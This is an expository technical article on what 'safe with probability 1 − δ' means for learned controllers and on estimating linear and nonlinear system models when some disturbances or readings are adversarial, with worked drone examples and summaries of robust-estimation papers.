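# High-Probability Safety Guarantees for Learned Controllers Under Adversarial Disturbances

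## What "safe with probability at least 95%" means for a learned controller

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for its motors, valves or brakes. A learned controller depends on at least one component estimated from data. This can be a model of how the system moves, a policy (the control rule itself, tuned by trial), or a safety certificate (a function whose values prove that the system stays inside a permitted region). Designers use learned controllers for drones, cars and industrial plants when they cannot write an accurate model by hand. Because the data are finite and noisy, a safety proof usually shows only that the controller is "safe with probability at least 1 − δ". The failure probability δ is the highest probability that this safety claim is false when all the proof's assumptions hold. Setting δ = 0.05 gives 95%.

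The guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions do. Most proofs treat wind, friction and sensor error either as random draws from a fixed distribution or as unknown quantities below a known limit. An attacker who pushes the vehicle, spoofs a sensor or edits a log file can break either assumption, and δ then no longer bounds the probability of a safety violation.

### From data to a safe controller

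Take a one-kilogram drone that moves only up and down. Its state is its height and vertical speed, and its input is the thrust. A disturbance is an outside influence that changes the actual state, such as wind. An observation is what the sensors report. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k),$$

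where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the input, $w_k$ the disturbance, $y_k$ the observation and $v_k$ the measurement noise. The controller picks $u_k$ after seeing $y_k$. For this drone, "safe" means that it never hits the floor.

The usual proof has two steps. First, the designer uses the data to compute a confidence set, which contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. Then the designer looks for a controller that is safe for every model in the set. If the set contains the true model, this controller keeps the real system safe, so the real system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability comes entirely from the first step, because the second considers the worst case over the set. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls one version of this method "coarse-ID control", because a coarse model is good enough if its error bound is valid. *On the Sample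 Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017) works out the method for linear systems with quadratic costs and traces many of its principles to the 1990s.

The drone descends at 2 m/s, and at full thrust it has 4 newtons left for braking after the motors have cancelled gravity. A steady downdraught reduces that by θ newtons, so the braking distance is $2^2 / (2(4-\theta))$ metres, which is 0.67 m for θ = 1. If the data only narrow θ to between 0.73 and 1.27, the controller has to plan for 1.27 and start braking at 0.73 m. The extra distance is needed because θ isn't known exactly. The same thing happens in higher dimensions in the linear models that Schoellig and colleagues discuss. The designer adds the model error to the real disturbance and applies a robust control method to the sum.

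*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys "direct" methods, which go from recorded data to a controller or certificate without building a model first. It groups their guarantees by source: statistical sampling, a known limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes between neighbouring points (Lipschitz continuity), or known structure in the equations. The δ appears mainly in the statistical guarantees, while a Lipschitz guarantee holds only if the constant used to limit that rate of change is valid.

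### What is random, and what the 95% describes

Suppose the interval for θ came from 100 noisy readings. The 95% probability is taken over all the sets of 100 readings that the noise could have produced. If many engineers each collected fresh readings and followed the same procedure, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains θ, and therefore a safe controller. Once one engineer has her readings, her interval either contains θ or misses it, and she can't tell which from the theorem. The 95% therefore describes the procedure, and it applies to a single controller only in the sense that the procedure produced that controller.

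In a Bayesian analysis, by contrast, the 95% is a degree of belief about the particular system being controlled, and it is only as good as the prior and the data behind it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) models the unknown force on a real quadrotor as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and computes a 95% band for the force at each state given the flight data. In one flight, the band that the software fitted to the first ten seconds of data proved too narrow. The measured force kept approaching its edge, and the paper describes the resulting safe region as overly permissive. A backup controller had to keep the drone away from the ground until a refit on twenty seconds of data gave a better band.

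The probability can also be taken over gusts during the flight, the data set aside to calibrate an error margin, or the starting position. The starting position is easy to overlook. A controller that is safe "with probability 95%" over random starting positions may crash every time from 5% of them.

### "99% safe, with 95% confidence"

Many claims have two probabilities, one inside the other. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, give a clean version (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Their procedure looks at recorded disturbances and either accepts or rejects a certificate, with the guarantee

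$$P_{\text{data}}\Big[\text{accept} \Rightarrow P_{\text{flight}}[\text{safe for } k \text{ steps}] \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over the gusts in a future flight, and the outer probability is over the gusts that happened to be recorded. "99% safe, with 95% confidence" means ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

The plainest way to earn such a claim is to fly tests. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the formula for a finished design and $n$ independent tests that played no part in the design. With $k$ failures, the bound ε solves

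$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} \varepsilon^j (1-\varepsilon)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

With no failures, this simplifies to $(1-\varepsilon)^n = \delta$, so 299 flawless flights support "99% safe, with 95% confidence". Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 688 flawless flights, but raising the safety level to 99.9% at the original 95% confidence takes 2,995.

Merging the two numbers gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, on the chance that a newly built controller crashes on its first flight. This combined figure does not show that a bad draw of data affects every flight of the resulting controller. If a thousand drones carry the same software, then in 95% of cases the operator should expect at most ten crashes per thousand flights, and in the remaining 5% the theorem puts no limit on the number.

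The formula bounds the probability that a controller is both unsafe and accepted, but not the share of accepted controllers that are unsafe. If a workshop builds 100 controllers that each crash on slightly more than 1% of their flights, about five will complete 299 test flights without a crash and be accepted. All five certificates are false, so 100% of the accepted controllers are unsafe, even though the mathematics is correct.

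### At one point or everywhere, on average or for this data set, now or for ever

The band of Fisac and colleagues gives a pointwise guarantee, meaning that it contains the force with probability 95% at each state taken separately. A uniform guarantee would require it to contain the force at all states together with that probability. A drone passes through many states, and if the errors at 25 of them were independent, the band would be right at all 25 with probability 0.95 to the 25th power, or about 28%. Neighbouring states have similar errors, so the real probability is higher, but it is hard to compute. Fisac and colleagues report that numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 points. A crude fix is to divide δ by the number of points, which for 25 points widens a normal band from 1.96 to 3.09 standard deviations. A follow-up with a simulated drone, *Scalable Learning of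 Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), used a 99.7% band, which makes an error at any one state less likely but is still a pointwise guarantee.

The distinction matters most when someone selects the point after seeing the data. An optimiser searching for the best-looking certificate will favour one whose bound is wrong in the optimistic direction, and an adversary will steer towards the state where the band fails. Wu and colleagues criticise several earlier papers for applying an inequality for one fixed certificate to a certificate that depends on the data, a step they say needs further justification. Their own two-layer claim is pointwise in another respect, since it holds for each starting state separately.

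A 95% guarantee may hold only on average over the datasets that could have been collected. Suppose we fly 19 times under unchanging conditions and use the largest deviation from the planned path as a safety margin. A twentieth flight will exceed this margin with probability at most 1/20, because the flights are exchangeable (reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution) and each of the twenty is therefore equally likely to be the worst. But this probability is an average over all possible sets of 19 flights. For about 38% of those sets, the next flight stays inside the margin with probability below 95%, and for about 14%, with probability below 90%. A data-conditional guarantee gives 95% confidence that the margin computed from the recorded flights will contain the next one with probability at least 95%. By the formula in Paccagnan and colleagues, this requires 59 flights instead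 of 19.

Time is the remaining dimension. A drone that survives each second with probability 0.999, independently of the others, survives an hour with probability below 3%. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, show how much more an all-time guarantee needs. They consider continuous dynamics and independent random disturbances that can land near any point of a known bounded set. Under those conditions some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe for ever if and only if there is a robust invariant set: a region from which no sequence of allowed disturbances, however malicious, can push the system out. Roughly, random wind that blows for ever will sooner or later produce any finite run of bad gusts. Their certificate therefore has a worst-case core, and the probability concerns only whether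 the system reaches that core safely. It is also uniform over the certified starting states. (Data analysis has its own version of the trouble: an engineer who recomputes a 95% interval after each reading and stops when she likes the answer needs a test valid at all times.)

### What an adversary may do

An adversary model states what an attacker may alter, how much, how often and with what knowledge. Without one, "safe under attack" has no definite meaning. The common limits on "how much" differ a good deal in their consequences, as the average of $n$ wind readings shows:

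- The attacker may shift every reading, each by at most $b$. The average then moves by at most $b$. No cleverer estimator removes the error, because readings that are all 0.5 too high look exactly like a wind that is 0.5 stronger.
- The attacker may alter only a few readings, but by any amount. One reading shifted by 1,000 moves the average of 100 readings by 10, while the median hardly notices.
- The attacker controls a fraction ε of the data, so the number of bad readings grows with the data set. More data do not dilute the damage.
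- The attacker has a total budget $B$ for all shifts added together. The average moves by at most $B/n$. A budget of 50 shifts the average of 100 readings by 0.5 and that of 10,000 readings by 0.005, so here more data do help.

If one crash may have been logged as a success, a tester needs 473 apparently flawless test flights, instead of 299, to claim "99% safe, with 95% confidence".

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker who fixes the attack in advance cannot exploit the noise. An adaptive adversary chooses each action after seeing what has happened so far, and can hold back a gust until the drone is low and descending fast. Someone with access to the complete log can overwrite the five highest of 100 readings instead of five at random, which lowers the average by about an extra 0.1 when the noise is standard normal. Proofs that rely on errors averaging out often need each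 error to be independent of the past, and an adaptive attacker breaks that independence. Worst-case control does not need it. Fisac and colleagues treat safety as a game against a disturbance that may take the most harmful value inside the band.

What the attack changes also matters. A gust changes the drone's physical state, and the sensors measure the change correctly. Observation corruption changes the drone's measurements or records but not its physical state, so the drone may brake at the wrong height even in still air. Poisoning alters the data used to train, calibrate or design the controller, so every drone running the resulting software has the damage before take-off.

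A safety guarantee may not hold when disturbances fall outside the adversary model. In the last experiment of Fisac and colleagues, a light quadrotor flew near the floor with a safety controller designed for any unmodelled vertical acceleration up to 2 m/s², a fixed bound with no probability attached. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the ground. Without a check on whether the bound still matched the measurements, the drone struck the ground repeatedly. With the check running, the controller detected the mismatch and kept the drone away from the airflow. The worst-case argument was valid in both flights, but the bound it assumed was wrong. Relying on an assumption that is false for the real system is called misspecification, and no choice of δ accounts for it.

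### Five bad readings out of a hundred

Back to the downdraught. The drone takes $n$ = 100 readings of a constant force θ, each with independent standard normal noise, and averages them. For noise of this kind, and more generally for sub-Gaussian noise of the same scale (noise whose large values are at least as rare as a normal distribution's), the average $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$P\big(|\hat\theta - \theta| > r\big) \le 2e^{-nr^2/2}.$$

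Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for $r$:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \approx 0.27 \quad \text{for } \delta = 0.05,\ n = 100.$$

This interval is a little wider than necessary if the noise is exactly normal. The classical radius is then $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.196, and the wider interval's coverage, the probability that it contains the true value, is about 99.3%.

Suppose someone lowers five of the readings by 10 newtons each. The average drops by 5 × 10/100 = 0.5 newtons, nearly twice the interval's radius. The interval then contains θ only if noise raises the average by at least 0.23 newtons, which is 2.3 standard deviations. Coverage falls from above 95% to about 1%.

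In the landing example, the drone needs 0.67 m to stop when the true downdraught is 1 N. The attacked interval is typically centred on 0.5 N and ends at 0.77 N, so it misses the true force. The controller, which is safe for every force in its interval, therefore starts braking at 0.62 m, and the drone hits the floor at about 0.5 m/s.

Collecting more data makes this worse. With 10,000 readings and the same corrupted fraction, the radius shrinks to 0.027 around the same wrong centre. The controller plans for at most 0.53 newtons, brakes at 0.58 m and lands at about 0.7 m/s. Coverage is practically zero, even though the interval is a tenth as wide as before.

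Adding 0.5 to the radius restores the guarantee only if the attacker can move the average by no more than 0.5, so this repair requires knowing the attacker's budget. With 100 readings, the widened interval reaches 1.27 and the drone brakes at 0.73 m. If ten readings are bad instead of five, the widened interval's coverage falls back to about 1%.

A better estimator relaxes part of this. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study data in which a fraction ε comes from an arbitrary source (Huber's contamination model). For the median they give the 95% radius

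$$\sqrt{2.1\pi}\left(\frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}} + \varepsilon\right)$$

when $1/\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon$ is small enough. For ε = 0.05 that comes to about 0.48 with 100 readings and 0.16 with 10,000, whatever the size of the shifts. The formula still contains ε, though, and the data cannot reveal ε, because the corrupted readings may look like perfectly good ones.

What if the engineer knows only that ε is at most 5%? Luo and Gao prove that an interval which must stay valid up to that cap, but should be short when the data are cleaner, cannot in general have a length below the order of

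$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}.$$

This holds even if ε is zero, so allowing for contamination widens the interval even when the data are clean. Halving $1/\sqrt{n}$ takes four times as many readings, whereas halving $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ means going from 100 readings to 100 million. Luo and Gao also construct an interval of the optimal order, but its constants are large. At 95% the formula needs more than 600 readings to give any interval, and with 10,000 clean readings its radius is about 0.62. Putting the 5% cap into the median formula gives 0.16. That simpler interval never shrinks below 0.13, so the adaptive one must eventually become narrower, but only with more data than a drone could collect. A trustworthy cap on ε is therefore far more useful for this drone than a method that works without one.

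The achievable length of a confidence interval depends on how the readings are corrupted. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, assume that a fraction of the readings have shifted true values while the measurement noise stays intact. This covers five real gusts passing the drone during the test, whereas Huber's model also covers someone rewriting the log. With ε unknown and the noise level known, the shortest achievable length on clean data is then of order $n^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 readings, ignoring constants, that is 0.1, compared with 0.33 under Huber's model and 0.01 for an engineer who knows the data are clean. The engineer has to choose between the two models before seeing the data, because Wang and colleagues show that a procedure valid for every attack in Huber's model cannot also reach the shorter length when only gusts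 occur.

Computation becomes a second obstacle when several forces are unknown. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, find much the same logarithmic penalty for a vector of $d$ unknown means. They also give evidence that, for a broad class of algorithms, the computation needed to approach the optimal set grows faster than any fixed power of $d$. Efficient methods exist when ε is known.

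Some problems avoid this penalty. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) estimates the coefficients of a linear regression in which an unknown fraction ε of the noise terms is arbitrary. Its intervals are valid without knowing ε and have length of order $1/\sqrt{n(1-\varepsilon)^2}$, the same as if ε were known. A constant wind is hard to distinguish from a constant error in the corrupted measurements. But a coefficient that relates the force to something the engineer can vary, such as airspeed, leaves a pattern in the data that corruption does not reproduce if it does not depend on airspeed.

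## Learning a linear model when some disturbances are attacks

The regression intervals of Xie and colleagues are valid because the corruption does not depend on the quantity that the engineer varies. A moving system gives no such protection. The engineer has to learn how the next state depends on the current one, and an attacker who sees the current state can make each push depend on it too. The simplest case is a linear system without inputs,

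$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ lists the $d$ state variables at step $t$, $A$ is an unknown $d \times d$ matrix and $w_t$ is the disturbance. The engineer records the states correctly and wants an estimate of $A$, with a confidence set around it from which to design the controller. (Altered recordings call for other methods, as do disturbances that may strike at every step up to a hard bound.)

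### What least squares needs

Least squares chooses the matrix that minimises $\sum_t \|x_{t+1} - A x_t\|_2^2$. With one state variable, $A$ is a single number $a$, and the estimate works out as

$$\hat a = a + \frac{\sum_t x_t w_t}{\sum_t x_t^2}.$$

If each $w_t$ has mean zero given the past, the products $x_t w_t$ tend to cancel. Over $T$ steps, the numerator then grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and the denominator grows like $T$, so the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

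An explicit bound for Gaussian noise comes from *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, and Kanakeri and Mitra (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, use it as their benchmark. The engineer runs $N$ independent trajectories of $T$ steps, each from the zero state, and fits the last step of each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat A - A\| \le \frac{c_1}{\sqrt{g}}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

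provided that $N \ge c_2\, d \log(1/\delta)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. Here $g$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $I + AA^\top + \dots + A^{T-1}(A^{T-1})^\top$, and it measures how far the noise has moved the state in the direction where it moves least. The noise level itself does not appear, because louder noise blurs the data and stirs the state in the same proportion.

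In one long trajectory the states depend on each other, which makes the proof harder but leaves the rate the same. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes*, split each disturbance into its mean given the past and a remainder. For a linear system whose matrix has norm ρ < 1, the remainder adds to each row of the estimate an error of order at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}\,\log\!\left(\frac{d\,\sigma}{\lambda(1-\rho)\delta}\right)}$$

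with probability at least 1 − δ, once $T$ is large enough. Here σ is the sub-Gaussian scale of the disturbances, and λ² is a lower limit on the expected squared movement of the state in every direction. If the mean given the past is zero, the remainder is the whole disturbance and this is the full least-squares bound.

With sub-Gaussian noise, the error bound depends on δ only through log(1/δ). For noise with only a finite fourth moment, Kanakeri and Mitra's least-squares argument gives a bound with 1/δ in place of log(1/δ). At δ = 0.001, this makes the error bound about 12 times as large, ignoring constants.

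A non-zero mean does worse damage. If $w_t$ has mean $m_t$ given the past, this adds $\sum x_t m_t / \sum x_t^2$ to the error. Both sums can grow in proportion to $T$, so the ratio need not shrink. For example, if $a = 0.5$ and the disturbance is a constant 1 plus independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation 1, the estimate converges to 0.875, and the $1/\sqrt{T}$ interval shrinks around that value. The engineer can fix this case by fitting a constant term alongside $a$. But an attacker who adds $-0.3x_t$ to ordinary noise moves the estimate to 0.2, and a constant term doesn't help, because the data are exactly what a system with $a = 0.2$ would produce.

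### A perfect fit to the wrong system

An attacker who can push the state at every step can mislead the learner without any noise. Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, consider a system with $a$ and $x_0$ both between 0 and 1 and the attack $w_t = -\mathrm{sgn}(x_t)$, which has size 1 and the opposite sign to the state. The state then changes sign at every step, so any method that fits $x_{t+1}$ by a multiple of $x_t$ gives a negative estimate of $a$, although $a$ is positive.

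With $a = 0.5$ and $x_0 = 2/3$ the deception is perfect:

$$x_1 = 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} - 1 = -\tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad x_2 = 0.5 \cdot \left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + 1 = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

and so on for ever. The records fit $x_{t+1} = -x_t$ with zero residual, while the true model misses by 1 at every step. A textbook interval, which estimates the noise from the residuals, has zero width around −1. A better estimator can't help either, since an undisturbed system with $a = -1$ would produce the same records. An engineer who knows that $|a| < 1$ could reject −1, but then the attacker can use $w_t = -1.4x_t$, and the data fit $a = -0.9$ just as well.

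If the engineer now adds an input, the system becomes $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$. Under the false model, $u_t = x_t$ is the ideal choice because it brings any state to zero in one step. On the true system with no disturbance, it gives $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t$, so a state that starts at 2/3 exceeds 38 after ten steps. A test during the attack would not reveal the problem, because the attacked system moves from 2/3 to 1.5 × 2/3 − 1 = 0, exactly as the false model predicts. The growth begins only after the attack has stopped and a disturbance moves the state away from zero.

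Some limit on the attacker is therefore necessary. Kim and Lavaei limit how often attacks occur, but allow them in any direction and place almost no limit on their size.

### A median in place of a mean

Their estimator replaces squares by absolute values. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|x_{t+1} - A x_t\|_1,$$

where the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. With one state variable this sum equals $\sum |x_t|\,|r_t - a|$, where $r_t = x_{t+1}/x_t$ is the ratio of successive states. The minimiser is a weighted median of the ratios, with weights $|x_t|$. (Least squares gives their weighted mean, with weights $x_t^2$.) If there is no disturbance between attacks, every clean step has a ratio of exactly $a$. So when the clean steps carry more than half the total weight, the median is $a$ with no error at all.

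For example, suppose $a = 0.5$ and an attacker adds 10 at two of five steps, which gives the states 8, 4, 12, 6, 3, 11.5. The ratios of each state to the previous one are 0.5, 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 3.83. The clean steps have 8 + 12 + 6 = 26 of the total weight of 33, so the ℓ1 estimate is exactly 0.5, while least squares gives 0.76.

With several state variables the corresponding condition has to hold in every direction. The true $A$ is the unique minimiser if, for each coordinate $i$ and each unit vector $y$,

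$$\sum_{t:\, w_t^i = 0} |y^\top x_t| \;+ \sum_{t:\, w_t^i \ne 0} \mathrm{sgn}(w_t^i)\; y^\top x_t \;>\; 0.$$

To see why, we can start at the true matrix and change row $i$ slightly. A clean step had zero residual, so the change can only increase its contribution to the loss. An attacked step had residual $w_t^i$, and the change raises or lowers its absolute value depending on the sign. The condition requires the total loss to rise whichever way the row changes. Because the loss is convex, a strict minimum among nearby matrices is also the only minimum overall.

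The condition includes the sign of an attack but not its size. Size matters indirectly, because a large push produces a large state, which carries more weight at the next step. In the five-step example, this worked against the attacker because clean steps followed the first push.

The theorem covers attacks that occur with probability $p < 1/2$ at each step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimator has $A$ as its only solution when

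$$T \ge C\,\frac{d\,\max\{1,\tau^{10}\}}{p(1-2p)^2(1-\|A\|_2)^2}\,\max\left\{1,\ \log\frac{d\,\tau}{\delta(1-2p)(1-\|A\|_2)}\right\}.$$

Here τ is the ratio of the disturbances' sub-Gaussian scale to the minimum excitation that an attack provides, and $C$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The threshold of one-half comes from a pairing argument. Kim and Lavaei first consider attacks whose sign in each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, given the past. The signed terms in the condition then average to zero and the clean terms are never negative, so the condition holds for any $p$ below 1. For attacks that may always push in the same direction, they pair each real attack with a hypothetical one that is equally frequent and opposite in sign. Real and hypothetical attacks together occur with probability $2p$ and have balanced signs, so the first result applies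 if $2p < 1$. Shrinking the hypothetical attacks to zero turns their steps into clean ones, which can only make the condition easier to satisfy.

This result is remarkable for a design that builds a confidence set and then a worst-case controller, because the set shrinks to a single matrix. Since δ appears only inside the logarithm, waiting somewhat longer makes the guarantee hold at all later times simultaneously. But the engineer can't work out how long to wait, because the formula contains $p$, $\|A\|_2$, τ and $C$. Above τ = 1, doubling τ multiplies the leading factor by about a thousand, and raising $p$ from 0.40 to 0.49 multiplies it by about 80.

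She also can't confirm the fitted model by checking that it leaves zero residual at most steps, because both the true matrix and the false model in the sign-flip example pass that test. The test is informative only if attacks are in the minority, which she can't establish from the records alone.

### The premises one by one

**Contraction.** The matrix must satisfy $\|A\|_2 < 1$, so that it shortens every vector. This is stricter than stability, which allows the state to grow temporarily before it decays. The drone from the landing example is not even stable without a controller. In each 0.1-second step, its speed persists and its height changes by a tenth of its speed, which gives a matrix of norm 1.05. An existing controller would have to stabilise the drone before the theorem could apply, and even then the matrix might have norm above 1.

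The assumption about size is that, given the past, each disturbance is sub-Gaussian with a scale below a common limit. Any attack whose force stays below a fixed maximum satisfies this, so the physical limits of an attacker's equipment ensure it. The limit can be very large, and the engineer can run the estimator without knowing it.

Recovering $a$ exactly requires the disturbance to be zero at clean steps. Even slight noise scatters the ratios at those steps around $a$, so no estimator can recover $a$ exactly. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, the error cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

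**Excitation.** For some λ > 0, every attack must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+w_t)(x+w_t)^\top \mid \text{past}\big] \succeq \lambda^2 I \quad \text{for every vector } x,$$

so that the next state has an expected square of at least λ² in every direction. Choosing $x$ to cancel the mean of $w_t$ shows what this involves: even someone who knows the whole past and the attacker's strategy must find the push unpredictable in every direction. A fixed rule such as $-\mathrm{sgn}(x_t)$ doesn't qualify. It is an odd thing to ask of an adversary. The reason is that nothing else moves the state in this model, and a state at rest carries no information. An attacker who knows $A$ and gets the very first step can choose $w_0 = -Ax_0$. The state drops to zero and stays there, and the engineer learns nothing more until the next attack.

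**Timing.** The attacker may choose each push after seeing all past states, but a coin with probability $p$ decides when a push is possible. Without this random timing, the ℓ1 estimate can be wrong even when attacks are rare. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and the attacker strikes 4 consecutive steps in every 100. The first push takes the state from almost zero to some size $M$, and each of the other three flips its sign. The state then halves at each of the 96 clean steps. In the weighted median, the three flips carry a total weight of $3M$, while the clean steps carry less than $M + M/2 + M/4 + \dots = 2M$. The ℓ1 estimate is therefore −1 instead of 0.5, although 96% of the steps are clean.

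Adding a little random jitter to the pushes would satisfy the excitation premise and still leave the estimate close to −1, so the error comes from the timing alone. If each step were attacked independently with probability $p = 0.04$, the probability of a run of four attacks starting at any given step would be about 1 in 390,000. An engineer could overcome this attack by counting ratios, since 96 of every 100 equal 0.5. That remedy fails under ordinary noise, which swamps the tiny states late in each cycle.

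### The simulations

Kim and Lavaei tested the estimator on random matrices. In one experiment the matrix had norm 0.6, and each attack pushed every coordinate, with equal probability, either 1 to 3 units away from zero or 10 to 20 units towards and past it. The signs were balanced but the mean was not zero. The ℓ1 estimator recovered the matrix exactly in every scenario, though later when the system was larger or attacks were more frequent. The error of least squares levelled off instead.

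In the other experiment, the attacks almost always pushed in the positive direction, by about 100 or 300 units depending on the sign of the state, and the matrix had norm 0.95. The estimator succeeded up to $p = 0.47$. Closer to one-half, its error jumped between zero and positive values, and at $p = 0.5$ it levelled off like the others. These results agree well with the theorem, including the steep increase in waiting time near the threshold. But the simulated attacks satisfied every assumption of the theorem, including random timing and no disturbances between attacks, so the experiments don't show how the estimator would perform against a real attacker whose attacks satisfy none of them.

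### When the engineer sees only part of the state

Most systems have fewer sensors than state variables, so the engineer applies inputs $u_t$, records outputs $y_t$, and tries to learn how each output depends on recent inputs. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (Kim and Lavaei, 2025) lets the engineer inject random Gaussian inputs, which supply the excitation that previously had to come from the attacker.

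An attack's effect persists in the hidden state and corrupts later outputs. If the model covers the last $2k$ inputs, an output is clean only when none of the preceding $2k-1$ steps had an attack. The ℓ1 argument requires most outputs to be clean, which holds when the attack probability at each step satisfies $p < 1/(4k-2)$. This limit is 5.6% for $k = 5$ and 2.6% for $k = 10$. Recovery is exact if the effect of the system's past vanishes completely within $2k-1$ steps. Otherwise an error remains. Increasing $k$ shrinks this error exponentially but also lowers the limit on $p$.

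The same pair relaxed the threshold later. Kim and Lavaei (2025), in *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks*, allow any $p$ below 1/2 and let the accuracy suffer instead. They now use $k$ for the number of recent inputs in the model. Let $s$ be the largest whole number up to $k-1$ with $p < 1/(2s)$, and let ρ be the factor by which the effect of an old disturbance fades per step. More than half of the outputs then have no attack in the preceding $s$ steps. Older attacks are still present in the hidden state, but they have faded by $\rho^s$, and the error is of that order. It does not fall further with more data. For ρ = 0.8 and a long enough model, ignoring constants:

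| Attack probability $p$ | $s$ | $\rho^s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |

So the relaxed theorem does cover an attack rate of 40%, but the error bound at that rate is unlikely to help much in designing a controller.

The ℓ2 version minimises the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the residual vectors, without squaring them. It is the same as the ℓ1 estimator when there is only one output. For $r$ outputs, it removes a factor of $\sqrt{r}$ from the error bound, so extra sensors no longer weaken the guarantee.

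An engineer who knows which actuators an attacker can reach may be able to reduce the error. If the immediate effect of an attack can be distinguished from the lingering effects of earlier ones in the sensor readings, the error is of order $(\rho/(1-p))^s$, where $s$ no longer depends on $p$. This helps as long as $p$ is below both 1/2 and 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8, $p = 0.1$ and $s = 20$, the factor is 0.09 instead of the 0.41 in the table. The method requires a much longer experiment and recovers only certain combinations of the model's coefficients. It can also flag the steps at which an attack took place.

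All these guarantees apply only after a minimum amount of data has been collected. For the period before that, Kim and Lavaei analyse an algorithm that updates its estimate as readings arrive, under the stricter limit $p < 1/(2(k-1))$. They bound the error averaged over possible runs, rather than giving a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. When the engineer knows little about the true model, the bound at time $t$ shrinks like $k/\sqrt{t}$ until it reaches a floor of order $k^{1/4}\rho^{(k-1)/2}$. With prior information about the model, the bound falls exponentially in time to a lower floor of order $\rho^{k-1}$.

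### Nonlinear systems

Kim, Fang and Lavaei (2026) extend the method to nonlinear systems in *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks*. They approximate the output as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the last few inputs, such as polynomials, and estimate the weights with the ℓ2 estimator. With a memory of $m$ steps, the attack probability must be below $1/(2m)$. The error is of order $\rho^m$, plus a term for the imperfect approximation, and again does not vanish with time. A longer memory reduces the error but permits fewer attacks and needs more data and computation.

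Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no estimator can avoid the remaining error. They construct two systems that behave identically whenever the hidden state is above 1 and differently near zero. If the attacks keep the state above 1 throughout, the two systems produce the same records, yet their undisturbed responses differ by an amount of order $\rho^m$. The proof needs attacks that grow with the length of the experiment, because the state decays between attacks and the longest gap between attacks grows with that length. Whether the error is equally unavoidable against an attacker of fixed strength is an open question.

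Their simulations used a system with 100 state variables, 5 inputs and 10 outputs, and attacks that averaged 300 or 1,000 units per coordinate. The ℓ2 estimator settled at a small error, but least squares did not. The error settled lower with more memory and higher with slower fading, consistent with the bound. The ℓ2 estimator also did better than least squares in a simulated power grid with sensors on only some of the generators, where the attacker injected large amounts of power with the same sign as the operator's input.

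### Ordinary noise and attacks together

The least realistic assumption is that there are no disturbances between attacks, and Kim and Lavaei drop it in their 2026 paper. They first consider the case where the disturbances are either all noise or all attacks, but the engineer doesn't know which. The Huber loss, which squares small residuals and takes the absolute value of large ones, works in both cases. If the switch happens at residual size μ, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ under noise alone (given some conditions on the noise) and stays of order μ under attacks alone.

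When noise and attacks are both present, this compromise fails, as does every method that minimizes a convex loss that treats positive and negative residuals alike and grows without limit. If the noise is symmetric and has a continuous distribution, then for any attack probability above zero, some attacks keep the estimate from converging to the truth. One such attack is a push of constant, sufficiently large size in the direction of the current state.

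Without noise, the clean steps give the total ℓ1 loss a sharp corner at the true value. One-sided attacks tilt the loss, but the minimum stays at the corner unless the tilt is steeper than the corner's sides. Noise rounds off the corner, so even a slight tilt moves the minimum away from the true value.

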